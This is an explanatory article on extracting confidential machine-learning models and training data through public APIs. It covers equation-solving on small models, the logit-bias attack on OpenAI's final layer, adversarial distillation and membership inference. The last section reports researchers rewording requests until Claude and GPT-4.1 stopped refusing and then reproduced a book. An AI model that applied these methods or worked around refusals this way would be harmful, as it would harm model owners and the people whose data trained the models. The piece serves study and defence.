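# Deploying confidential machine-learning models through public APIs: safeguards against extraction and the responsibility of providers

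## Confidential models, public access and the harms of extraction

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It turns a new input into an output, such as a borrower's history into an estimate of default risk, an email into a label of "spam" or "not spam", or a question into a page of text. Many companies that own such models keep them and sell the outputs through a prediction API (application programming interface), which lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prediction APIs from training APIs, through which a customer sends data to a cloud company that fits a new model to it.

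A confidential model is one whose owner sells or gives access to its outputs but keeps its parameters (the numbers set by training), training data or internal reasoning secret. Each output reveals a little about the model, so someone who collects enough of them can build a copy or work out some of the parameters. Researchers call this model extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted models running on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. The same concern now applies to the language models that companies sell by the token (a word or piece of a word).

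### Why owners keep the model and sell the answers

The obvious reason to keep a model confidential is the money spent on developing it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the final training run is often the smaller part of the cost, since finding the right design and settings can cost more and collecting the training data is also expensive. An owner who handed over the model would give away the results of all this spending.

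Tramèr and colleagues add two reasons to keep a model confidential that have less to do with price. First, a model can leak information about its training data, which may be sensitive, as with health records. Second, some models are used for security tasks that depend on secrecy. A fraud detector, for example, is much less useful once fraudsters know how it identifies fraud.

### What comes back from one request

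Experian's *VantageScore 3.0 & 4.0 Guide*, written for programmers who connect to the credit bureau's systems, includes a sample request for a credit score. The request contains an access token for the caller, a token representing the consumer, a code for the purpose of the enquiry and a choice between two versions of the scoring model. It has no field for income or debts, because Experian already holds the consumer's file. The reply is a full credit report containing names, addresses, employers, any bankruptcy, and each loan with its payment history. According to Experian's *Credit Profile Details*, the scoring model adds a code for the model, the score, and two-character "score factor codes" that indicate the main reasons for the score.

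Plaid, an American company that links bank accounts to financial apps, sells a newer score of this kind. *Plaid LendScore* (Young, 2025) describes a model trained on nearly one billion transactions. Once a borrower agrees to share bank data, the lender calls the API and gets a number from 1 to 99, with codes for the reasons behind a refusal. The codes are meant to help lenders comply with American credit law, so a provider in this market cannot simply return less information.

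These replies are useful to someone who wants to copy the model. A score on a scale of 99 gives them far more information than a "yes" or "no", and the reason codes hint at which inputs mattered. Experian's reply also includes much of the borrower's file alongside the score it produced. But each query needs a real person, so the caller cannot make up borrowers. The services that Tramèr and colleagues studied did not have this restriction. They accepted any input the caller invented, and some allowed fields to be left blank. Nearly all returned a confidence value, which is the probability that a classifier assigns to a label.

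A language model accepts any text as input. The sample request in *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, is for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The API returns two blocks, the second of which contains the answer, 21, with an explanation. The first contains either a summary of the reasoning the model wrote before answering or, by default on the newer models, no readable text. It also contains a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back unread when the conversation continues. A different model writes the summaries, and no setting returns the original reasoning in readable form.

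Those withheld intermediate steps are called protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the API never shows the reasoning tokens but charges the customer for them as output. The customer can therefore learn from the bill roughly how long the hidden reasoning was.

OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists the parts of a reply, which include the message, the reason the text stopped (a natural end, a length limit or a content filter), the name of the model and the token counts. An optional field matters a good deal for extraction. For each token in the answer, it gives the caller the logprob, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and a list of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI gives real values only for the twenty most likely tokens at each position and a dummy value of −9999 for the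 others. Like a classifier's confidence value, a logprob reveals how close the model's decision was as well as the decision itself.

### What an extractor can take

Extraction usually targets a model's behaviour. The extractor (any person or body that queries a model to copy it or to recover what it was meant to keep secret) sends many queries, stores the answers and trains another model on the query-answer pairs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers do it openly with models they own or have permission to use. Without the provider's permission, it is called adversarial distillation and usually breaches the terms of service. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* that a copy can reproduce valuable abilities without recovering a single parameter or training record.

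Parameters are harder to extract, and queries alone cannot identify the exact set the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues show why for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Multiplying everything that feeds into one such unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $c$ does not change the network's outputs, so many different sets of parameters give identical answers. An extractor can hope for at most a functionally equivalent copy, which matches the original on every possible input. Even that can be impractical, since the same paper constructs small networks that need an exponentially growing number of queries to copy. The known successes against large language models are partial. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered some of the weights of models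 in commercial use.

Training data can leak in several ways. Training-data extraction recovers actual records or passages from a model's answers. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training set. Model inversion uses the model's confidence values to approximate a training example. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites attacks that extracted personal information from deployed language models and verbatim training text from models including ChatGPT. It adds that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage is repeated in the training data.

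Finally, extraction can target text that the provider or its customer withholds, such as protected reasoning or the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business puts in front of every conversation, and it often contains the business's commercial and safety rules. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, well-designed questions can often extract it. Anthropic puts attempts to extract reasoning in their own category. On several recent models, a request that tries to get the internal reasoning into the visible answer may trigger a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

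### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy $\hat{f}$ of a model $f$ can be good in two ways. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, $\Pr[\hat{f}(x) = y]$, where $y$ is the true answer for the input $x$. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, $\Pr[\hat{f}(x) = f(x)]$. Because fidelity does not depend on $y$, a faithful copy must repeat the original's mistakes. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, since a copy that agrees with the original on ordinary inputs may disagree with it on unusual ones.

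Suppose a lender's model predicts whether each of 100 past loans was repaid, and gets 10 wrong. Copy A gets 8 wrong, only 2 of which the original also got wrong. Copy B gets the same 10 wrong as the original, plus one more.

| | Right, out of 100 | Same answer as the original, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 92 | 86 |
| Copy B | 89 | 99 |

Copy A is more accurate than Copy B but matches the original less closely. It disagrees with the original on 14 loans, of which it gets 8 right and the original gets 6 right. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) argue in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that an extractor's choice of copy depends on the purpose. A rival lender who wants to stop paying for predictions would take A. A fraudster who wants to know which applications the original will approve would take B, because it reproduces the original's decisions more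 closely, including its mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

Language models show the same split between accuracy and fidelity. Liu and colleagues ran six extraction methods against one large open model, allowing each 1,000 queries. One method, Model Leeching, produced a copy that averaged 61.05% on six standard tests, almost level with the best result of 61.12%. Yet it came last on a measure of how closely the copy's free-form text resembled the original's, scoring 0.073 against the leading method's 0.349. This is probably because Model Leeching keeps only the bare answer from each reply and discards the wording. The accuracy figures need some caution because the small model used as the copy could already follow instructions, so some of its score will reflect ability it had from the start. The gap in fidelity is still large, and a provider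 who tested suspected copies only for resemblance to its own model could easily miss this one.

### Who is harmed

Extraction deprives a model's owner of revenue. Tramèr and colleagues describe a customer who copies a model to avoid the query charges. They also describe a less obvious loss to the cloud company, which may train a customer's model cheaply and expect to recover the cost from later predictions, but cannot do so if the customer extracts the model and leaves. The temptation to extract a model depends on the price of queries. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries where owners sold access to their models. A million predictions at that rate cost $500, which few businesses would go to much trouble to save. They have more reason to extract a model that is expensive to query or that a rival could resell.

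People whose records were used to train the model suffer a different harm, a loss of privacy, which is hard for them to notice because they may never have heard of the API. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis. Copying the model can make this worse, since many privacy attacks work better with direct access to the model than through an API. Jagielski and colleagues note that membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training set, benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the original's confidence values. Someone who extracted a model for commercial reasons can therefore use the copy to attack these people's privacy without querying the provider again.

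When the model is a detector, extraction harms the people it protects, such as email users, cardholders or the users of a network. A spammer with a copy of a filter can test thousands of versions of a message unobserved on a private computer and send only the one that gets through. The copy can be imperfect as long as it makes the same mistakes as the original.

The public bears the risk when a copy has a language model's abilities but not its safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that used only harmless queries to copy a medical language model into a model of a different design. The copy's safety behaviour collapsed. A plausible explanation is that the original has no reason to refuse harmless questions, so the copy has no refusals to learn from. *Let Them Steal* (2026), however, cites a 2024 extraction method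 that transferred both the abilities and the safety properties. This is only modestly reassuring, because the extractor chooses the method. Many safeguards are also outside the model. Content filters, usage monitoring and the power to close an account stay with the provider, and a copy runs without them. This is part of why the distillation campaigns of 2024–2026 worried people other than the shareholders of the companies concerned.

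### The parties

The developer trains the model. The host, which may be a different company, runs it on its own machines and answers queries. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude models, and AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes how the full reasoning leaves Bedrock only in encrypted form. "Provider" means whichever of the two offers access. A reseller stands between the provider and the buyer, so the provider may know much less about who is sending the queries. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, for example, describes a single interface to the models of many providers.

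The business customer buys access to the model and builds a product on it, such as a lender's application form or a shop's chat assistant. The end user uses that product. Data subjects are the people whose records are in the training data. An end user can also be a data subject, for example when a borrower's past loans were used to train the model that scores their new application.

Researchers also send queries, sometimes a great many, to test a model for bias, security flaws or memorised text. To the provider, this can look much like extraction. Tramèr and colleagues avoided extracting other people's models by training the target models in their own accounts, and they reported the results to the affected services in February 2016. Another approach is to design audits that reveal little about the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes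 queries that check a model for unfair treatment of groups, and proves that, under standard assumptions, reconstructing the model from the replies would be computationally hard.

An extractor may be a paying customer, an end user with a script, or a competitor buying through a reseller. The provider sees only accounts and queries, and any useful answer it sells reveals something about the model to whoever receives it. This raises the question of what a provider must do for its deployment to count as careful. It also leaves open who is responsible for the harm when extraction succeeds anyway, and whether they answer to the owner who lost a model or to the people who lost their privacy or protection and had no say in how the API worked.

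## How answers reveal the model

How much an answer reveals about a model depends on how precise the answer is and how large the model is. A few dozen precise answers are enough to reconstruct some of the simplest commercial models completely.

### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is a common method for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

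$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights $w$ and one constant $\beta$, so the extractor has $d+1$ numbers to find. If the API returns a confidence value $p$ for an input $x$, the extractor can compute the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $w \cdot x + \beta$. Each answer gives the extractor one linear equation, and $d+1$ answers determine the model as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

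Suppose a model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. The extractor knows none of these numbers and sends three queries.

| Input | Confidence value | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + \beta = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. The extractor can now work out any other answer without paying for it. The input (1, 1), for example, has log-odds of 1.5 and a confidence value of 0.8176.

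Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of logistic regressions and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. On Google's service, at 2016 prices, that would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so training a model on millions of records instead of a thousand doesn't make it harder to copy. The extractor could usually submit the records of $d+1$ real borrowers instead of invented ones, provided they can see exactly what went into the model and the API returns an exact probability.

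The same idea extends to larger models, though less neatly. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that sorted people into five classes and had 530 unknown parameters. Each answer contained five confidence values, so 265 queries were enough for a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. These equations are not linear, so a computer has to search for parameters that reproduce the answers. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, this search is already much like training a copy. It could end on parameters that fitted imperfectly, and reaching the same 99.96% took 11,125 queries.

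Decision trees need a different method because they have no smooth formula to reverse. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above some threshold, until the input reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which has a label and a confidence value. The confidence value depends on the training records that ended up in that leaf, so it often differs from leaf to leaf and can be used to identify them. The extractor changes one feature of the input at a time and watches for the confidence value to change. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an object of size 50 lands in one leaf, while sizes 0 and 100 land in others. Repeatedly halving the ranges between 50 and the other two sizes shows that the leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. Once the extractor has done this for every feature, they know all the conditions for reaching that leaf, and each new confidence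 value they have seen indicates another leaf to explore.

This method cannot distinguish between leaves that share a label and confidence value. One tree, built from a survey about how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of the two, and the basic search produced a copy that agreed with it on 92.45% of test inputs. BigML's service made extraction easier by accepting inputs with blank fields. When the tree tested a blank field, the service stopped there and returned the value for that point, which let Tramèr and colleagues trace the tree from the top down. The copy of the steak tree made this way matched the original on every tested input. So did the copies of four of the seven other trees they tried, and the remaining three agreed on more than 99.6% of inputs.

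Those tree tests ran on a local computer. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked stand-in models over the internet, in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. All four copies below agreed with their originals on every input tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records on income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
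| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon models cost $0.07 and $0.15 to copy. Amazon's service had one obstacle to copying, apparently by accident. By default it sorted numerical inputs into bins before applying the regression, and Amazon documented this step only in part. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins with the same halving search they used on trees. They guessed the undocumented details, built a copy based on that guess and checked it against the service's answers.

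### Later tests on commercial services

The 2016 results came from small models whose type the extractor knew or could guess. The arithmetic still works on any API that returns exact confidence values from a logistic regression, but many commercial services now run deep neural networks of undisclosed design. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and colleagues tested such services from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They sent written reviews or photographs of faces, collected the confidence values for each sentiment or emotion, and trained their own network to reproduce these values.

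The copies were useful but not exact. With about 12,000 queries on one collection of faces, the copy of Microsoft's model agreed with the original 84% of the time and the copy of Amazon's 64%. Copies of the review models agreed with the originals on 84% to 92% of reviews. A small number of queries was enough to produce most of this agreement. A copy of Microsoft's face model made with only 256 queries agreed with it 69% of the time, and going from about 8,000 to 12,000 queries added a single percentage point. Laboratory studies had reported that an extractor could save queries by choosing them cleverly, but Liang and colleagues found that one such method gained less than a point against the commercial services and often did worse than choosing queries at random.

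The copy's starting point mattered far more. A language network trained from scratch agreed with Amazon's review model 36% of the time, but the same network reached 84% when it had first been trained on a large body of public text. So a good deal of what looks like extraction is ability the extractor already had, and the provider's answers only adapt it to the task. The range of inputs used to make the copy also mattered. A copy made with photographs of exaggerated, posed expressions agreed with Amazon's model on 78% of such photographs but on only 34% of a more natural collection.

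Liang and colleagues also used a log of more than 1.7 million queries that other researchers had sent to commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Attacks rebuilt from the log did not become consistently easier or harder over that period. The largest jump was at Microsoft, where agreement on one collection rose by almost six points in a year, coinciding with an apparent update that made the model more accurate. They concluded that most of the companies had probably built no specific defence, though they inferred this from outside and could not have distinguished a weak defence from none.

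### One layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported another exact recovery, this time of only the final layer of two much larger models, OpenAI's ada and babbage. The attack cost under $20.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to produce a score, or logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden dimension $h$ is much smaller than $l$. In the open model LLaMA 7B, for example, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000. All 32,000 logits therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, which leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect.

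A toy model shows how logits can reveal a model's hidden dimension. Its vocabulary has four tokens, its hidden state is two numbers $(a, b)$, and its final layer computes the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $2a-b$. A prompt with hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and one with hidden state (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other answer is a weighted sum of these two. For instance, the hidden state (3, 2) gives (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first answer plus twice the second. If an extractor who sees only the logits finds that each new answer is a weighted sum of two earlier ones, they can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

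With a real model, the extractor collects the logits for $n$ different prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Because $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the unseen hidden states, the rank of $Q$ (the largest number of columns of which none is a mixture of the others) cannot exceed the hidden dimension $h$, and it reaches $h$ once the extractor has enough varied answers. In practice, rounding prevents any column from being an exact mixture, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where they drop almost to zero. On an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the method's estimate was off by one.

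OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens instead of logits, and let callers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushed them into the top five, next to the token the model would otherwise have chosen. All five logprobs in a reply contained the same unknown term, which cancelled when the extractor subtracted one from another. Correcting for the bias then gave the differences between the logits, which were enough for the attack. The extractor repeated this process four tokens at a time. This took up to 20 million queries for ada and 40 million for babbage, but the queries were so short that they cost only $4 and $12.

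The attack gave hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had never published. It also found the hidden dimension of two versions of the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI confirmed these results but asked the researchers to keep the numbers private. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole final layer of those models would cost between $2,000 and $8,000 in queries, and they did not try it.

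Even for ada and babbage, the attack recovered the final layer $W$ only after multiplication by an unknown square matrix $G$. If the final layer were $WG$ and every hidden state were multiplied by the inverse of $G$, the logits would be the same, so no set of queries can distinguish the two. Rescaling in ReLU networks creates the same sort of ambiguity. The final layer is also a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the total.

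Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath, where the relation between parameters and logits is no longer linear. Earlier exact attacks on small networks changed an input very slightly and measured the effect, which an extractor cannot do with words. A model's width suggests its total size, which competitors would like to know, but Carlini and colleagues could find no immediate practical use for the extracted layer. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

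### Turning answers into training data

In distillation, "teacher" is the usual name for the model that supplies the answers, and "student" for the one that learns from them. The extractor throws out the teacher's poor answers and uses the rest to fine-tune the student, which can already write and is often a model whose parameters are free to download. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

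$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This training makes the student more likely to write each token that the teacher wrote, given the tokens before it. The formula does not include the teacher's parameters, so the student can have a different design and be a fraction of the size. Training makes the student more like the teacher only on the kinds of prompt that the extractor sent. An extractor who collects a million answers about programming will get a student that programs better but won't pick up most of the teacher's other abilities.

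Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used to train that year's leading models, usually with a developer's own large model as the teacher.

Final answers are the easiest output to collect and are enough for many tasks, but reasoning is more useful. A student model that sees only "21" as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 has little to imitate, whereas the steps that lead to 21 give it a method it can use on other numbers. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the collection of reasoning as one of the most urgent threats. It describes extractors who ask for the reasoning directly and others who submit their own reasoning and ask the teacher model to criticise and improve it.

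Extractors also target the grades a model gives to other models' answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training favours the attempts that a grader scores highly. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but judging a long piece of software takes a capable model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants stronger American action against Chinese extractors, says that these extractors use American models as graders and to clean their training data.

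People in the field disagree about how much the gradings are worth. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that graders give messy signals during reinforcement learning and that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way. He thinks distillation matters mainly earlier, when a developer moves into a new field and needs a first set of worked solutions, perhaps a million prompts in all, with a great deal of training still to follow. Lambert, an open-model researcher, offers no measurements for this. CNAS has none for its side either, and reasons largely from the money and effort that Chinese companies put into collecting outputs.

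### What a student gains

The clearest public figures concern R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek openly distilled by fine-tuning several smaller models on R1's written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Model sizes count only the parameters in use at any one time.

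| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but loses almost two thirds of it on the harder AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. A provider who judged the damage by MATH alone would greatly overestimate it. These students also learned from the full text of R1's reasoning, whereas someone querying a model with protected reasoning would first have to extract it.

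Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skill from factual knowledge, which a test score combines. The facts were tables of random digits, which a student model could only memorise, and the skill was combining results from those tables in branching calculations. Students whose teacher had the extra skill solved 79% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students whose teacher had extra facts correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about those facts. On real tasks, the same training raised mathematics scores by about 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

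An extractor may still be able to copy a provider's factual knowledge. In the method that Tang and Yang tested, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token of it. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for text that the caller supplied, but Carlini and colleagues reported in 2024 that it no longer did, so an extractor would struggle to use this method. The training objective also affected how much factual knowledge the student learned. The standard version weights each disagreement between the two models by the student's probabilities, which probably gives the student little push towards an answer it considers almost impossible. When Tang and Yang weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead, much of the factual learning returned. Ordinary fine-tuning on collected answers is closer to this second version, and it can teach whatever facts those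 answers contain.

Verbatim text from the teacher's training data seems to transfer less well. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that student models learned the teacher's general ability but not most of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, although it cites a 2025 machine-translation study that found the opposite.

Very small student models can learn the form of a good answer before they can get its content right. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained students on summaries of court opinions written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or by the open model Qwen3-14B. After training, students of every size left out less. But those with 0.6 billion parameters made more factual errors than without training, and with GPT-5-mini as the teacher, errors began to fall only somewhere between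 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student of similar size closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summarising news articles and about a third of the gap in classifying them. It also tended to make things up when the article was short. The researchers had not yet calibrated the automated judges that scored quality in that study, so the percentages are approximate.

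In the legal study, Qwen3-14B was the better teacher at every student size, on both omissions and errors, even though anyone can download it. Lambert reports a similar pattern in open projects that build training sets for reasoning, where the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected model. A provider may therefore lose less than it fears when someone copies its strongest model, and an extractor may do nearly as well with a free one.

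Nobody outside the companies has measured what a large developer gains by distilling a closed commercial model. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the extracted data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation lets a developer approach the leading models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The savings on a narrow skill can be much larger, and the data needed is modest, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. But Epoch AI expects a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task to still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

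## How answers reveal training data, and what training can prevent

A model usually fits the records it was trained on a little better than other records, and the difference can show in its answers. An outsider may learn from a small medical model that a particular patient was in the training data, or get whole chapters of a book from a large language model.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, someone who already has a record, such as a patient's age, test results and diagnosis, sends it to the model and looks at the confidence value for the correct answer. A very high value suggests that the record was in the training data, but it could also mean that the case is easy.

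*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Reza Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the attack, dealt with this problem by training imitations of the target model. They trained some of these "shadow models" with the record and some without it. Suppose the models trained with the record give the right diagnosis a confidence of about 0.98, and those trained without it give about 0.85. If the target model returns 0.97, the record was probably in its training set.

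Researchers judge such an attack by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members (records that were in the training set) that the attack identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Suppose 100 of a city's 10,000 patients were in a study, and two attacks each try to identify them.

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members named | Non-members named |
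|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 10% | 50 | 990 |
| Attack B | 5% | 0.01% | 5 | 1 |

Attack A finds ten times as many members, but about 95% of the people it names were never in the study. Attack B exposes only five people, but an insurer who acted on its results would usually be right. For this reason, researchers report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

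Many reported successes at identifying text from a language model's training data came from badly designed tests. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple classifier that identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, using only the words in each article and not the model. The test therefore mostly measured how Wikipedia had changed.

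Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. They took a version of each model saved partway through training and compared texts used before that point with texts used after it. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only in whether the model had been trained on them. They ran six published attacks on five models from the Pythia family, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacks had true-positive rates between 0.6% and 2.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. None of the attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

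Those attacks avoid the heavy computation of training imitation models. To find out whether a stronger attack would do better, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack clearly beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. In one test, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be members were members. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were members.

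The attacks by Hayes and colleagues give only weak evidence that a company used someone's record, and they take a lot of computing. Each attack required training 128 imitations of the target model. It also required the probability that the target gave to the record's text, which many APIs don't return. A large language model that sees each text once is therefore a poor target. Smaller models trained many times on the same few records are more exposed. When Hayes and colleagues trained one model on the same data ten times, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. The results for large models therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital that repeatedly trains a model on its own patients' records. A publisher with thousands of documents also has a better chance of detecting that its data was used than a single patient does, because newer attacks combine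 the weak signals from many records to test whether a whole collection was in the training set.

### Model inversion

In model inversion, the extractor has only part of a record and uses the model to guess the rest. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2014 with models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's details and genetic variants. An extractor who knows the patient's dose and other details, but not the genetic variants, can run the model with each possible variant. Suppose the model recommends 5 mg a day for one variant, 3.5 mg for another and 2 mg for a third. A patient who takes 3.4 mg probably has the second variant, unless that variant is very rare.

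In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues applied the idea to face recognition. They attacked a model that receives a photograph and returns a confidence value for each person in its training data. The extractor chooses a name, starts with an arbitrary image and keeps changing it to raise the confidence value for that name. Coarser confidence values make this search harder. The final image is the one the model associates most strongly with the name, and it may resemble the person without matching any photograph of them. If a label covers thousands of people, as "will default" does, the result is more like an average and may resemble nobody.

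A natural measure of success for the faces is how often people can identify the right person from the reconstructed image. For the drug doses, it is how often the guessed variant is correct, compared with guessing only from how common each variant is.

A correct guess about a patient's genes may not come from that patient's record. The warfarin attack relies mainly on the medical fact that people with certain genetic variants need lower doses, so it can also work on patients who were never in the training data. Those patients may well object to a stranger guessing their genes, but leaving their records out does not prevent it. To measure how much the model leaks about its training records, a researcher has to compare the attack's success on people inside and outside the training set.

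Some models contain training records, which makes this guesswork unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a kernel logistic regression model, which classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples, and recovered a good deal of information about individual examples. Their attack on Amazon's service also revealed summary statistics about the training data, because Amazon had set its bin edges according to the distribution of values in that data.

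### Verbatim recall

A language model can reproduce passages of its training data word for word. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) credits a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others with the first demonstration. In 2023, researchers used simple, repetitive prompts to get training text out of ChatGPT, including one verbatim passage of slightly over 4,000 characters. In the usual laboratory test, researchers take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. This test suits a model that continues whatever text it receives, but a chatbot tends to reply to the text instead.

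*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of commercial chatbots. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening sentence or so of a book and asked for the rest, then kept asking each model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many altered versions of the request until one worked.

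They measured success by the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The results below are for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
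| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and do not rank them. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused at the end of the first chapter, though it still reproduced about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

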